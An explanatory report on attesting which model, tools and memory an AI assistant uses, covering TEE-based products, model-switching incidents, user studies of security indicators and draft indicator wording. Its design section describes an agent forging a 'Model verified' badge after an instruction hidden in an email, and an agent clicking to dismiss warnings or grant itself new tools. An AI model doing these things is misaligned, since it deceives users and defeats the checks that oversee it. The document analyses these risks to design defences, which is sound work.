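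The main improvement is that the browser now encrypts each message for the TEE. According to Antipov, the browser obtains the TEE's public key, encrypts the question and the earlier conversation, and sends them to a gateway that Brave runs. The gateway can see the user's network address but can't read the text, and it removes the address before passing the message to NEAR AI. The TEE decrypts the message, runs the model and encrypts the answer. The browser creates a new temporary key pair for every request.

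In November 2025 Brave planned to let users repeat the attestation check in the browser, but eleven months later Antipov reported that Brave's infrastructure was still doing the check and that the move to the user's device was still planned. This also weakens the new encryption, because as long as Brave's servers verify which key belongs to a genuine TEE, they could in principle give the browser a key that Brave controls, and Brave could then decrypt the conversation. Brave also plans to publish a log of the TEEs' keys, which would make it hard to give one user a different key from everyone else.

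Brave tells users of its AI assistant, Leo, that "even Brave can't read" their conversations, "and you can verify it". An expert can study the source code that Brave and NEAR AI have published, but a Leo user still gets the verification result from Brave, the company whose service is being verified.

The announcement is also unclear about whether attestation verifies the model's identity. The part reposted on a Windows forum as *Brave Browser AI Leo Gets End-to-end Encrypted Chat* includes "the integrity of the model" among the things attestation confirms, but Antipov lists verification of the weights as future work. Brave intends to verify that the expected file is loaded and that optimised versions match the original GLM 5.3 Flash. The second check is harder and would need something like the signed pair of digests that Schnabl and colleagues use.

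Leo can search the web in this mode. The model sends its queries to Brave Search from inside the TEE and gets back extracts from web pages, so Brave's search service receives the queries but not the user's address or the conversation. A query about a rare disease or a particular employer can still reveal a lot by itself.

Leo keeps chats on the user's device, and the browser resends the earlier conversation with each request. NEAR AI therefore has no database of past chats that it could restore to an old version, but the user depends on the browser to keep the history intact and send all of it.

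It's less clear what a user would see if the check failed. Goodtech reports that the encryption keys become available only after attestation, so a failure should stop the conversation. During the earlier test phase, a user who tried another model in a TEE got an "API error" and asked in a forum thread, *GLM 5.1 with TEE*, whether their credentials were the problem. Brave's staff promised a fix and said they relied on an outside host whose reliability they couldn't control. Nothing in the thread suggests that attestation had failed. But a user who sees only "API error" can't tell whether the cause is a software bug or a server that failed a security check, and will probably try again or pick an unprotected model.

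Brave's help page *What are the differences between Leo's AI Models?* states that all models in Leo are "managed and operated exclusively by Brave". That can't be true of models that NEAR AI hosts. Probably nobody updated the page, which is a common way for an operator's declaration to become false.

### Checks that the customer can run

Developers who buy access to NEAR AI directly can examine the evidence themselves. When NEAR AI launched its own chat product, it promised an attestation for every answer, which customers can validate through public services run by Intel and Nvidia. The company also publishes scripts for checking the evidence. One, in its *nearai cloud verifier*, sends the model a question that requires a web search and tests whether the whole exchange works while encrypted. Only the search query leaves the protected machine. The script reports the result as an exit code,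 where 0 means success. If the test fails, it also prints the most likely cause, whereas Leo's users saw "API error".

The script's default model is "GLM-5.1-FP8", where FP8 indicates 8-bit weights. Consumer apps rarely display a model's precision, but the FP8 label, too, is part of a name that the operator chose.

NEAR AI added Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, to its cloud in August 2026 (NEAR AI, 2026). The company explained that in most deployments "the operator attests, the operator verifies", and the customer has to accept the result. An outside verifier makes it harder for NEAR AI to misreport its own evidence. But Intel also makes the processors, so its verification doesn't help a customer who doubts Intel's hardware.

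Solstone, a much smaller product, is an ordinary journal app that does the whole check on the user's device. It normally runs a small model locally, but offers the same model on rented machines in Microsoft's cloud for people with older computers. jer and extro (2026) explain in *confidential processing* that before the app sends anything, including a login credential, it verifies AMD's signature on the processor's report, a fresh statement from the virtual machine's TPM about what the virtual machine started, and separate evidence from the Nvidia GPU. It also refuses processors whose firmware is older than a set minimum. The expected values are part of the open-source release that the user installed, so the company can't change what the app accepts without publishing a new release for everyone. If any check fails, the app sends nothing and doesn't fall back to another service.

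This design is easier for a small company with one model and few updates than for Brave, whose users expect many models and frequent changes. But it shows that operators don't technically have to leave the check on their own servers.

Even a careful attestation check covers only part of a prompt's route. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes an experiment in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched whether anyone used them. The marketplace OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs models only in TEEs. Text can also leak from a gateway or a badly designed program, so this doesn't establish that a TEE's protection failed.

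### Products designed to prove privacy

Confer is a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messenger Signal. According to TechRadar's *Signal’s founder is taking on ChatGPT*, Confer encrypts chats with keys that stay on the user's devices, so it can't unlock stored conversations. Its client checks the server's attestation against reproducible builds and a public log of releases. This check happens on the user's side, but the user still gets the client from Confer.

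Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested software appears in a public log. The user doesn't see this check during the request, but can use the privacy settings to export a report of requests sent to Apple's servers.

Meta's Private Processing, announced in 2025, summarises unread WhatsApp messages and suggests replies. The app is meant to refuse a connection if the server's evidence doesn't match a digest in a log held by an outside company, although researchers later found that the evidence could be relayed from another machine. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) find AI features less concerning when they run entirely on the phone.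 They question whether TEEs on company servers keep messages private, rather than which model reads the messages.

Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on protected servers for Pixel phone features such as summaries of recordings and suggestions based on a user's messages. The largest chatbots may also adopt this approach. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 it was testing private inference, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier published white papers on it.

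| Product | What the check measures | Is the model named? | Who verifies | What the user sees | If the check fails | Tools and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | Hardware and server software; weights planned | Yes | Brave's servers | The protected model in a menu | Browser should get no key | Search runs in the TEE; chats stay on the device |
| NEAR AI's cloud | Hardware and server software | Yes | The customer, or Intel | Output of a script | Script suggests a cause | Search runs in the TEE |
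| Confer | Server software | Not part of the privacy claim | The user's client | A chat app | Client should refuse to connect | Stored chats encrypted with the user's keys |
| Private Cloud Compute | Server software in a public log | Only as Apple Intelligence | The user's device | Nothing at the time; a report in settings | Device does not send the request | Server deletes data after replying |
| Private Processing | Server software in an outside log | Only as Meta AI | WhatsApp on the user's phone | A summary or suggested reply | App should refuse to connect | Server does not keep messages |
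| Private AI Compute | Hardware and server software | Only as Gemini | The user's device | The feature's output | Device should refuse to connect | Server discards data after the session |

The last column mostly describes where data is stored and for how long. None of these safeguards would show a user whether an agent's notes are complete or up to date.

These checks can also be strict without verifying which model is running. A prompt stays private only if the measured program can't send it to anyone else, and that can be true whichever model the program loads. If the program doesn't hash the weights, the operator could replace a large model with a small one, and every privacy check would still pass because the prompt would still be private.

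Apple's plans illustrate that the privacy of a user's data is a separate question from which model answers. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini and would run on Apple's devices and in Private Cloud Compute. An iPhone owner could have the same privacy guarantee before and after that change, even though a very different model would be answering.

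The privacy systems already have protected GPUs, published server code and a client that compares digests, which is most of what a check of the model would need. They lack a digest of the loaded weights and a reference value from the developer. Brave has promised the weights digest.

Stronger privacy makes it harder to audit a service by replaying real requests, because a well-designed private service doesn't let the operator record prompts. Users would have to volunteer their conversations, or the replay would have to run inside the TEE.

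### The model's name in ordinary assistants

Most people use assistants that show no attestation result. ChatGPT and Claude display a model's name near the text box, while in early 2026 Gemini's menu offered modes such as "Fast" and "Thinking". Both kinds of label are claims by the operator, and a mode is the weaker claim because the operator can change the model behind "Fast" without making the label false.

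Services that resell several companies' models make the same kind of statement on those companies' behalf. DuckDuckGo's *What AI chat models are available?* explains that its chat service, Duck.ai, shows the current model's name, which users can click to choose another. The free models include Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and two open-weight models hosted by Tinfoil, a company that runs models in TEEs. All of them appear by name in one menu. Hardware evidence could support the names of the Tinfoil models, but for Claude, DuckDuckGo depends on what Anthropic tells it.

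Automatic routing makes it harder to tell from a single name which model answered. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each message, and OpenAI removed older models such as GPT-4o from the menu. Many users complained that the answers had got worse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the switching system had broken for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He promised to show more clearly which model was answering, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

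A second dispute followed in September, when users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that OpenAI was testing a system that sent individual messages in sensitive or emotional conversations to a model better suited to them. OpenAI had described this plan in a blog post weeks earlier, but the app gave no clear notice in the conversation, so the people affected learned of it from the change in tone.

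OpenAI's reason is serious, because a person in distress may be safer with a more careful model, and a prominent notice at that moment could feel like a rebuke. But the user had picked a model by name, and that name stayed on the screen. Turley added that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Its answer is the weakest kind of evidence unless OpenAI's software gives the model the correct name for each message, in which case the answer is as reliable as that software. A small label under each answer would have given users the same information without their having to ask.

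Labels under answers can also be wrong. In November 2025, users of the AI search service Perplexity complained that it was answering with cheaper models than the Claude model they had selected. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said that Perplexity switched to another model when the chosen one was unavailable, and that a bug made the label under some answers name the wrong model. An outsider can't easily distinguish such a bug from deliberate substitution, because both look the same on screen. A notarized transcript like those Grigor and colleagues built would have shown which company's server produced each answer.

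Some products tell users when they switch models. In 2025, Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, printed a message when it moved a user from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash because of slow responses. Programmers still objected to the switch, but they knew when it had happened and could stop working until the better model was available.

A correct model name does not guarantee the usual quality either. In August and September 2025, Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, which made the answers worse. In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Anthropic described this as a bug and said it never lowers a model's quality because of demand. It also said its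 privacy controls had slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations.

A digest of the weights would have revealed OpenAI's switches, because a different model was answering. But it would have missed Anthropic's error if both groups of servers held the same weights. Detecting that error would also require evidence of the serving software and its settings, and someone who knew which settings were right.

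### Tools and memories on screen

Mainstream assistants show some of their tool use as it happens. A user may see a notice that the assistant is searching the web, followed by a list of sources. A settings page lists connected services such as email or a calendar. The operator's software produces these notices and lists from its own records. They can help users notice an unexpected action, but users can't confirm from them that nothing was left out.

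Users can check an assistant's access to a connected account through the company that provides the account. For example, someone who has connected Gmail to another company's assistant can open their Google account and see which outside services have access to it. Google enforces those permissions, so its list is better evidence of what the assistant can reach than the assistant's own settings page. The list doesn't show what the assistant has done with that access.

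Memory displays are less complete. ChatGPT lets users read and delete saved memories from a list. In April 2025 OpenAI also let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats, but information from those chats did not appear on the list. A user who emptied the list could reasonably have believed that ChatGPT remembered nothing, even though the setting for past chats was still on. Claude condenses earlier conversations into a summary that the user can read and edit, which gives a better overview but omits some details.

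In January 2026, Google let Gemini draw on a user's email, photos and search history. It said that Gemini would try to refer to the information it had used, so that users could check it. The model itself writes this explanation, so it may mention an email that had no effect on the answer or leave out one that did.

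## User studies and what they imply for the design of an indicator

Nobody appears to have tested what people conclude from an AI agent's attested model name, tool list or memory. The closest evidence is a pair of surveys about TEEs, in which two of the four scenarios involved AI but none involved an agent. Other studies looked at smart cameras, smart speakers, messaging apps, secure desktops and web browsers. These are only analogies, but their participants also had to interpret a short message about a protection they could not see.

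### Explaining protected hardware to non-experts

In *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026) first collected 36 explanations of TEEs from company websites, news media, research papers and forums. Most mentioned isolation or hardware, and only four mentioned attestation. The researchers used the common themes to write twelve explanations of two or three sentences each.

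The opening sentence described a TEE as a technique for running programs securely. One version stopped there, another added that a TEE uses a protected area of the physical computer, and a third added that it works even if the rest of the computer is not trustworthy. The second sentence had a technical version, which used the phrase "confidentiality and integrity", and a plain version, which said that only authorised people can view or change the program and data. Half of the explanations had a third sentence saying that the TEE protects the program and data even when other software on the computer behaves maliciously.

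The participants were 966 US adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Only about 7% had heard of TEEs. In the first survey, 469 people each read one scenario about medical research and one about a smart-home device. The research was for either developing an AI diagnostic tool or deciding where to build a hospital, and the device was either an AI voice assistant or a smart light bulb. In every scenario, a TEE would protect the participant's personal data.

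Participants then judged ten statements true or false, so guessing would give 50%. They were right 86.5% of the time on the five statements about what a TEE protects and 71.5% of the time on the five about its limits.

The sentence about malicious software had the clearest effect. Of the people who had read it, 87.8% correctly rejected the claim that a disgruntled employee could get the data by installing a malicious program on the computer, compared with 74.0% of the others. The sentence multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.7 to 3.7 in three scenarios, and had no significant effect in the light-bulb scenario. Plain wording helped people understand that employees outside the team could not see the data, but this effect was significant in only one scenario. The estimated odds ratio there was 8.5, with a confidence interval from 2.2 to 56.7, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

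The evidence supports a narrower claim than McCall and colleagues' conclusion that plain explanations naming a specific threat work best. The sentence about malicious software almost states the answer to the question it helped with, and neither plain wording nor naming a threat significantly improved answers about a TEE's limits.

People had more trouble when they had to work something out. In the first survey, 87.2% knew that a member of the research or development team could access their data, but only 57.2% accepted that the same person could steal it and sell it. In the voice-assistant scenario, only 54.1% rejected the claim that the TEE ensures the improved AI will always recognise their voice. People did better on the diagnosis tool, where 82.2% rejected the claim that the TEE would make its diagnoses always correct. A user who sees "verified" beside a model's name could similarly assume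 that its answers are verified too.

The choice of explanation had no significant effect on willingness to use the technology. Depending on the scenario, 20–22.4% of people were definitely willing to take part or buy the device, and 50.4–55.7% said "maybe". Plain wording made people feel safer only in the light-bulb scenario.

The second survey, with 497 people, added a group that got no explanation. Some participants also received a list of questions and answers, including one on how attestation shows that a TEE is configured properly. The list raised the share who knew this from 36% to about 70%. But 70.4% of people without the list recognised that an insider could sell their data, compared with 60.1% of those who had to spend a minute on it and 54.8% of those who could choose to open it. When each scenario was analysed separately, this decline was significant in only one, so it may be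 partly due to chance. It is still a reason for caution about long explanations of attestation, because they may lead people to believe it protects them in ways it doesn't.

Information about TEEs made people more confident in the TEE itself. Among people who received it, 80.3% felt that using a TEE made their data definitely or somewhat safe, compared with 52.3% of those who received none. The information hardly changed how people felt about the company, the staff or the purpose of the project. A few were suspicious of the word "trusted" in the technology's name, and McCall and colleagues advise against telling people what to trust.

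### Why an earlier survey found more comfort

*Trust TEE?* (Musale, 2023), a survey of 1,049 US adults, reported that TEEs made people more comfortable with smart-home devices. Participants rated how acceptable it was for a smart camera or speaker to send recordings to recipients such as the police or health services, under conditions such as consent or a time limit on storage. Of the participants, 510 first watched a short video about TEEs, then rated devices whose cloud service used one. The other 539 rated devices without TEEs.

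Average comfort was higher with TEEs for most combinations. Without TEEs, people were in some cases significantly more comfortable with established companies than with small ones, and with audio than with video, but neither difference was significant with TEEs. TEEs did not change people's dislike of indefinite storage, their wish to give consent, or their concern for other people in the home.

Only 202 of the 510 people who watched the TEE video answered all three questions about it correctly, and those 202 were more comfortable than the rest. This doesn't show that understanding made them more comfortable, because people who already liked the technology may have paid more attention to the video.

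McCall and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to method. They asked about general willingness and safety, while Musale asked about sharing data under specific conditions. They also point out that a TEE does not address many privacy concerns, and suggest repeating the earlier study with their best explanations.

The conflict may also be smaller than it looks, because the evidence in *Trust TEE?* is weaker than its main claim. Direct comparisons found no significant difference in comfort between people with and without TEEs, whether the recordings were of the device's owner or of other people in the home. The conclusion that TEEs closed the gap between small and established companies is based on the gap being significant in one group but not the other, which does not establish that the two gaps differ.

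### Checks that people can watch or hear

Attestation normally happens out of the user's sight, but SCAtt-man, a 2023 method for smart speakers, makes it audible. A phone app and the speaker communicate in tones, so the user can tell which device is answering. The speaker has to solve a problem that uses its full capacity, so any malicious software running alongside would slow it down.

In a follow-up study, researchers simulated this check on two Amazon speakers and interviewed 35 people, most of them young and well educated. One speaker passed, and the other failed until the participant reset it. Sixteen people pressed a button on the app's start screen to read an explanation, and ten of them could later describe how the check worked. None of the 19 who skipped the explanation could. Short explanations on every screen made less difference. The people who pressed the button may have been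 more interested to begin with, so the explanation may not account for all of the difference.

Most participants thought the tones only meant that the check was in progress, and four who said they understood the process couldn't explain it. An animation of a padlock closing could similarly show an agent's user that something had happened without explaining what. Several participants were less worried about hackers than about what the speaker's maker does with recordings, which this check doesn't address.

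A user can't hear a server in a distant data centre, so the method doesn't transfer directly to cloud-based agents. It might suit an agent that runs on a device in the user's home.

### Words, icons and a separate screen

*On the Limited Impact of Visualizing Encryption* (Stransky, Wermke and colleagues, 2021) reports five online studies with 683 people about encrypted messaging apps. Most participants watched a video of a chat and rated the app's trustworthiness, security and privacy. The line "Messages to this chat are now encrypted" raised the combined rating by 0.68 points on the researchers' scale. The more precise "end-to-end encrypted" had no measurable effect. Adding a shield icon lowered the rating by 0.70 points, and animations didn't significantly improve on text alone.

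The text's effect only just reached statistical significance, and five other wordings had no significant effect. But a later study by Stransky and colleagues, with different participants and a made-up app, again found that a line of text helped. They conclude that an app's reputation and people's existing expectations matter more than how the app depicts encryption.

These ratings measure confidence, which is the wrong target for an attestation indicator. An indicator that makes everyone more confident is harmful if the model's name is only the operator's claim. A better test would swap the model for some participants and measure how many notice.

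*A Short Study on Security Indicator Interfaces* (Capelis, 2015) measured whether 20 people could tell safe login forms from unsafe ones by checking a small second screen, which simulated the output of protected hardware. A form was safe to fill in only if the screen displayed exactly "firefox". Participants were supposed to reject the form if the screen displayed anything else, such as "Firefox" or "f1refox", or was blank. In the last third of the test, the screen marked unsafe forms with the message "-INPUT INSECURE-" instead. Participants responded faster and more accurately to this message than to a blank screen, though by then they had also had more practice.

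Some participants preferred the capitalised "Firefox" and rejected the correct screen. Model names would be at least as hard to compare, since few users would notice "Qwen3.6" where they expected "Qwen3.8". The app should compare the names itself and display a plain warning if they differ. Capelis also recommends never letting attackers choose the words on the indicator, but an app that copies a model's name from the operator's record lets the operator choose them.

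### What happened to the browser padlock

Browsers provide the longest record of how people read a security icon. The padlock meant that the connection was encrypted and that the server had proved its right to use the displayed web address. Many people took it to mean that the website was honest, but criminals can get a certificate for their own address, so phishing sites displayed padlocks too. In Google's 2021 research, only 11% of participants correctly understood the icon.

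Extended-validation certificates were meant to identify the company behind a website. The issuer checked the company's legal registration, and the browser displayed its name in the address bar, often in green. In 2017 a security researcher registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky, unrelated to the well-known payments company Stripe, and obtained a valid certificate in that name. The issuer's check had worked as designed, but it did not require the name to be unique.

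Laboratory studies of such indicators had mixed results. Stransky and colleagues cite two studies in which additional signs for these certificates improved people's confidence and understanding, and a third, with 67 participants, in which people ignored the removal of security indicators from a banking website. In *On the Usability of Secure GUIs*, Filyanov, Nas and colleagues (2013) describe an eye-tracking study in which people found the padlock useful but rarely clicked on it, and stopped looking for security signs once they had logged in.

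Google found that people behaved much the same whether or not the address bar showed the name of the company behind a website. In 2019, Chrome and Firefox moved the name from the address bar to a panel that users have to open. In 2023, Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon. By then, almost all pages used encryption, and Chrome labelled the remaining ones "Not secure".

Agent interfaces can't follow that example yet. A warning works when the problem is rare, and today almost no agent offers evidence of its model. If every unattested agent had a red warning, people would learn to ignore it. For now, grey text such as "not checked" seems more sensible, with a strong warning only when an agent that normally passes the check fails it.

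### Who draws the indicator, and where

A chatbot's reply can contain bold text, symbols and sometimes images or small web pages, so an agent can print a green tick and the words "Model verified" in the middle of an answer. The operator may have put an instruction to do this in the system prompt, or an attacker may have hidden one in an email that the agent read. The badge would look convincing even if no check had taken place.

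Engineers call a protected connection between a user and trusted software a trusted path. For an agent, software that the user already trusts has to draw the indicator where the agent can't write. Which software can do this depends on whom the user wants protection from. The operator's own app can confine the agent's output to the conversation and draw the indicator outside it. That defeats fake badges from the model or from someone who has hijacked it, but a dishonest operator could still program the app to display a false result. To protect the user from the operator, the indicator has to be drawn by a browser, operating system or device from another provider. Brave's green label didn't meet this condition, because Brave provided both the browser that displayed it and the assistant.

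Some operating systems reserve a strip of the screen that applications can't draw on. Filyanov and colleagues describe several, including Trusted Solaris, which puts a coloured label on each window and displays the active window's security level in the strip. Such a system can't let an application fill the whole screen, because the application could then draw a copy of the strip. A separate light on the device avoids this problem. Another solution is a key combination such as Control-Alt-Delete, which the operating system always intercepts, but people have to remember to press it. Phones already have a simple reserved area, where the operating system displays a coloured dot while an app is using the camera or microphone.

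Filyanov and colleagues tested whether people would act on a reserved strip. They gave 26 students a laptop with two isolated environments, one for university services and one for ordinary use in Windows. The strip was green with the words "PIN Entry secured!" in the university environment and red with "No PIN Entry!" in Windows. When a task required their real student PIN, 20 of the 22 students who were in Windows switched to the university environment first.

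Later, while each student was answering questions on another computer, the researchers opened a fake copy of the university's login program in Windows. This time only 11 of 22 switched. The others typed their PIN into the fake while the red warning was still on the screen. Some said afterwards that they hadn't noticed which environment they were in. Placing the strip at the top or the bottom made no clear difference, though the groups were too small to rule out an effect.

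The strip was correct throughout, but half the students overlooked it when a familiar window was in front of them. An agent's fake badge could distract people in the same way. The agent must not be able to alter the real indicator, but software must also enforce a check before any action that could cause serious harm. For example, a payment tool could stay disabled until the app has verified the model and the tool list.

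An agent that operates the user's computer can click buttons as well as draw on the screen. If it could reach the indicator's panel, it could dismiss a warning or approve a new tool for itself, so the operating system would have to ignore the agent's clicks there. Some designs, including LockBox, which Capelis was working on, display a phrase that the user chose, so that a forger wouldn't know what to copy. An agent that takes screenshots could read the phrase, so the system would also have to leave the panel out of screenshots.

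An indicator is harder to design for voice because the agent's speech and any spoken verdict come out of the same loudspeaker. A special tone doesn't help if the agent can play sounds. A smart speaker could use a light that only its security software controls, or send the verdict to the user's phone. Neither option is available to someone who talks to an agent over an ordinary phone call.

When an agent runs inside another company's app, it can be unclear which company vouches for the indicator. If a travel company's agent answers in a messaging app, the app can label each message, but it first has to receive the evidence and either check it or send it to a verifier. It also has to attach the result to the right participant, since one conversation may include several agents. The travel company's agent may also pass part of the task to a hotel's agent that never appears on the screen. A single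 badge on the conversation would seem to cover all of these agents.

### Draft texts for one agent

Suppose an assistant runs the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, can search the web and handle email, and keeps notes about its user. The texts below are untested drafts with invented figures. Each pairs a statement with the limit people seem most likely to miss, because participants in the TEE surveys rarely worked out limits by themselves.

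| Claim | Draft text | Evidence that would justify it | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | "Qwen3.8-27B, 8-bit version, wrote this answer. It may still be wrong." | Fresh hardware evidence for this answer, with a digest of the loaded weights that matches a published one | The answer is correct |
| Tools | "Can search the web, read your mail and send mail without asking you. No other tools." | A measured gateway that carries every tool call and blocks unlisted ones | It will ask before it sends anything |
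| Tested capabilities | "In an October test, this model obeyed hidden instructions on 7 of 500 web pages. The test did not include email." | A signed test result with the same weights digest, and a record of the prompt and tools in the test | The agent is 98.6% safe |
| Memory | "The model received 3 of your 41 saved notes. Nobody has checked that they are true." | A signed record of the text the model received, and a memory digest that follows from the last one on the user's devices | These notes are accurate, and it knows nothing else about me |

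To justify "8-bit version" in the model text, the app needs either a published digest of that exact file or a signed record linking that file to the original. Without a measured digest of the weights, the text should be "The operator says this is Qwen3.8-27B. Not checked." For a closed model with a notarized transcript, accurate text would be "Anthropic's server sent this text. Nobody outside Anthropic has checked which model wrote it."

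The words "No other tools" are the riskiest part of the tools text. If one of the tools can run arbitrary code, the app would have to replace them with "It can also run programs, which may do other things."

For tested capabilities, a count with a date is harder to mistake for a general guarantee than a score or a row of stars. The text also has to mention any important difference between the tested agent and the one in use, such as email access. If the operator has rewritten the system prompt too, hiding the result might be better than adding a third qualification.

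The memory text shows how many notes reached the model but does not show which ones affected the answer. Because a false account number would pass every check, the app should display the note itself and its source before a payment: "Account 8820, saved on Monday from an email." A user who remembers giving the number in person might then spot the fraud.

Being honest about limits may make people less comfortable. One participant in the TEE surveys read that researchers were still improving ways to verify the software and concluded, "Sounds like there are still bugs". This reaction is bad for a company that wants more customers, but it is reasonable for a user deciding whether to give an agent access to a mailbox.

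Four sentences won't fit in a narrow strip on a phone, and past experience with browser panels suggests that many people never open the details. In the second TEE survey, 77% of the people who could expand the questions and answers did so at least once, but they were being paid for their attention. An app could instead show each sentence when it is relevant: the one about tools when the user connects an account, the one about notes before the agent acts on a note, and the one about the model when the model changes.

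### Old, incomplete and failed checks

The way a check ends should affect what the app does as well as what it displays.

| Situation | Draft text | What the app does |
|---|---|---|
| The server offers no evidence | "The operator says this is Qwen3.8-27B. Not checked." | Continues, unless the user requires a check |
| The server program matches, but nobody measured the weights | "Server software checked. Model not checked." | Continues, but never displays the model as checked |
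| The last evidence is too old | "Last checked yesterday at 14:02. Checking again." | Holds new messages until the check ends |
| No evidence arrives | "Could not complete the check. Nothing was sent." | Tries again |
| Genuine evidence contains an unknown digest | "This server is running a model file that the app does not recognise. Nothing was sent." | Stops and offers another service |
| The digest matches, but a reviewer has found a flaw | "This version has a known security flaw. Nothing was sent." | Stops until there is an update |

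A partial result is the easiest to overstate. If an app combined four checks into one badge, it might show "mostly verified" when three passed and one was missing, even though the missing check could be the one for the model. The app should name each part it didn't check.

The age of the evidence matters differently for each claim. An hour-old check of the weights may be good enough if the server has run without interruption, but tools and memory may have changed since then. A single "last checked" time for all three would make the memory result look more current than it is.

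The speaker app in the follow-up study had only one failure screen. It told people that the device might be compromised or that a transmission error might have occurred, and advised them to repeat the check and then reset the device. An agent's user could repeat the check but couldn't reset the server.

Users would also learn to retry, because most failures would be harmless. Suppose that 1 in 200 checks fails because of a network problem and 1 in 100,000 because somebody has swapped the model. Users would then see 500 harmless failures for every swap. Separate messages for the two cases would help, because software can usually tell missing evidence from genuine evidence with the wrong digest. But an attacker can block the evidence to make a swap look like a network fault, so the app should hold back the user's data in both cases, even if the messages differ. A wrong digest can also have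 a harmless cause, for example if the operator installed an update before the developer published its digest.

People disagree about whether to trust a device that fails a check and later passes. After the hacked speaker had been reset and passed its check, 17 of the 35 participants said they would treat it like any other speaker. Seven said they would be more sceptical and check it more often, and six said they would stop using it. An interface should therefore keep showing a failure after the next check succeeds, with a line such as "Failed on Tuesday, passed since", so that people can decide for themselves how much to trust the device.

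### Changes in the middle of a conversation

A label at the top of the screen describes the agent as it is now. If the service switches to a cheaper model after the tenth answer, the new name will also appear above all the earlier answers. A user who scrolls back could attribute those answers to the wrong model. Each answer needs its own record, which the app should keep even after the model changes again.

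If the app shows this record inside the conversation, as a line like "A different model answers from here," the agent could print a line that looks the same. The app could instead reserve a narrow margin beside the messages for its own marks. It could also display the record for an answer in the protected area when the user selects that answer.

Some changes need more than a mark. If the agent gains a new tool, the app should pause and show a prompt: "Allow this agent to send mail as you?" If the model changes while the user is only chatting, the app could just show a notice, but it should stop the agent if the user chose a particular model for a sensitive task. For memory, users would probably read a daily list of new notes, with the source of each, more carefully than a prompt for every one.

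The new model also reads the old model's answers as part of the conversation, so a mistake or a planted instruction in them can persist after the switch. If the switch happens after the tenth answer, the statement "Qwen3.8-27B wrote this answer" would be true of the eleventh even if its main argument came from the old model.

Answers usually appear word by word, but a signature covering the whole answer can arrive only at the end. Until then, the app can display "Checking" and should not let the agent act on the text. If the check fails after the user has read the answer, deleting it would be confusing, so the app could leave it in place, marked "The check on this answer failed." If the agent has already sent an email based on that answer, the user also needs to see which email it was and who received it.
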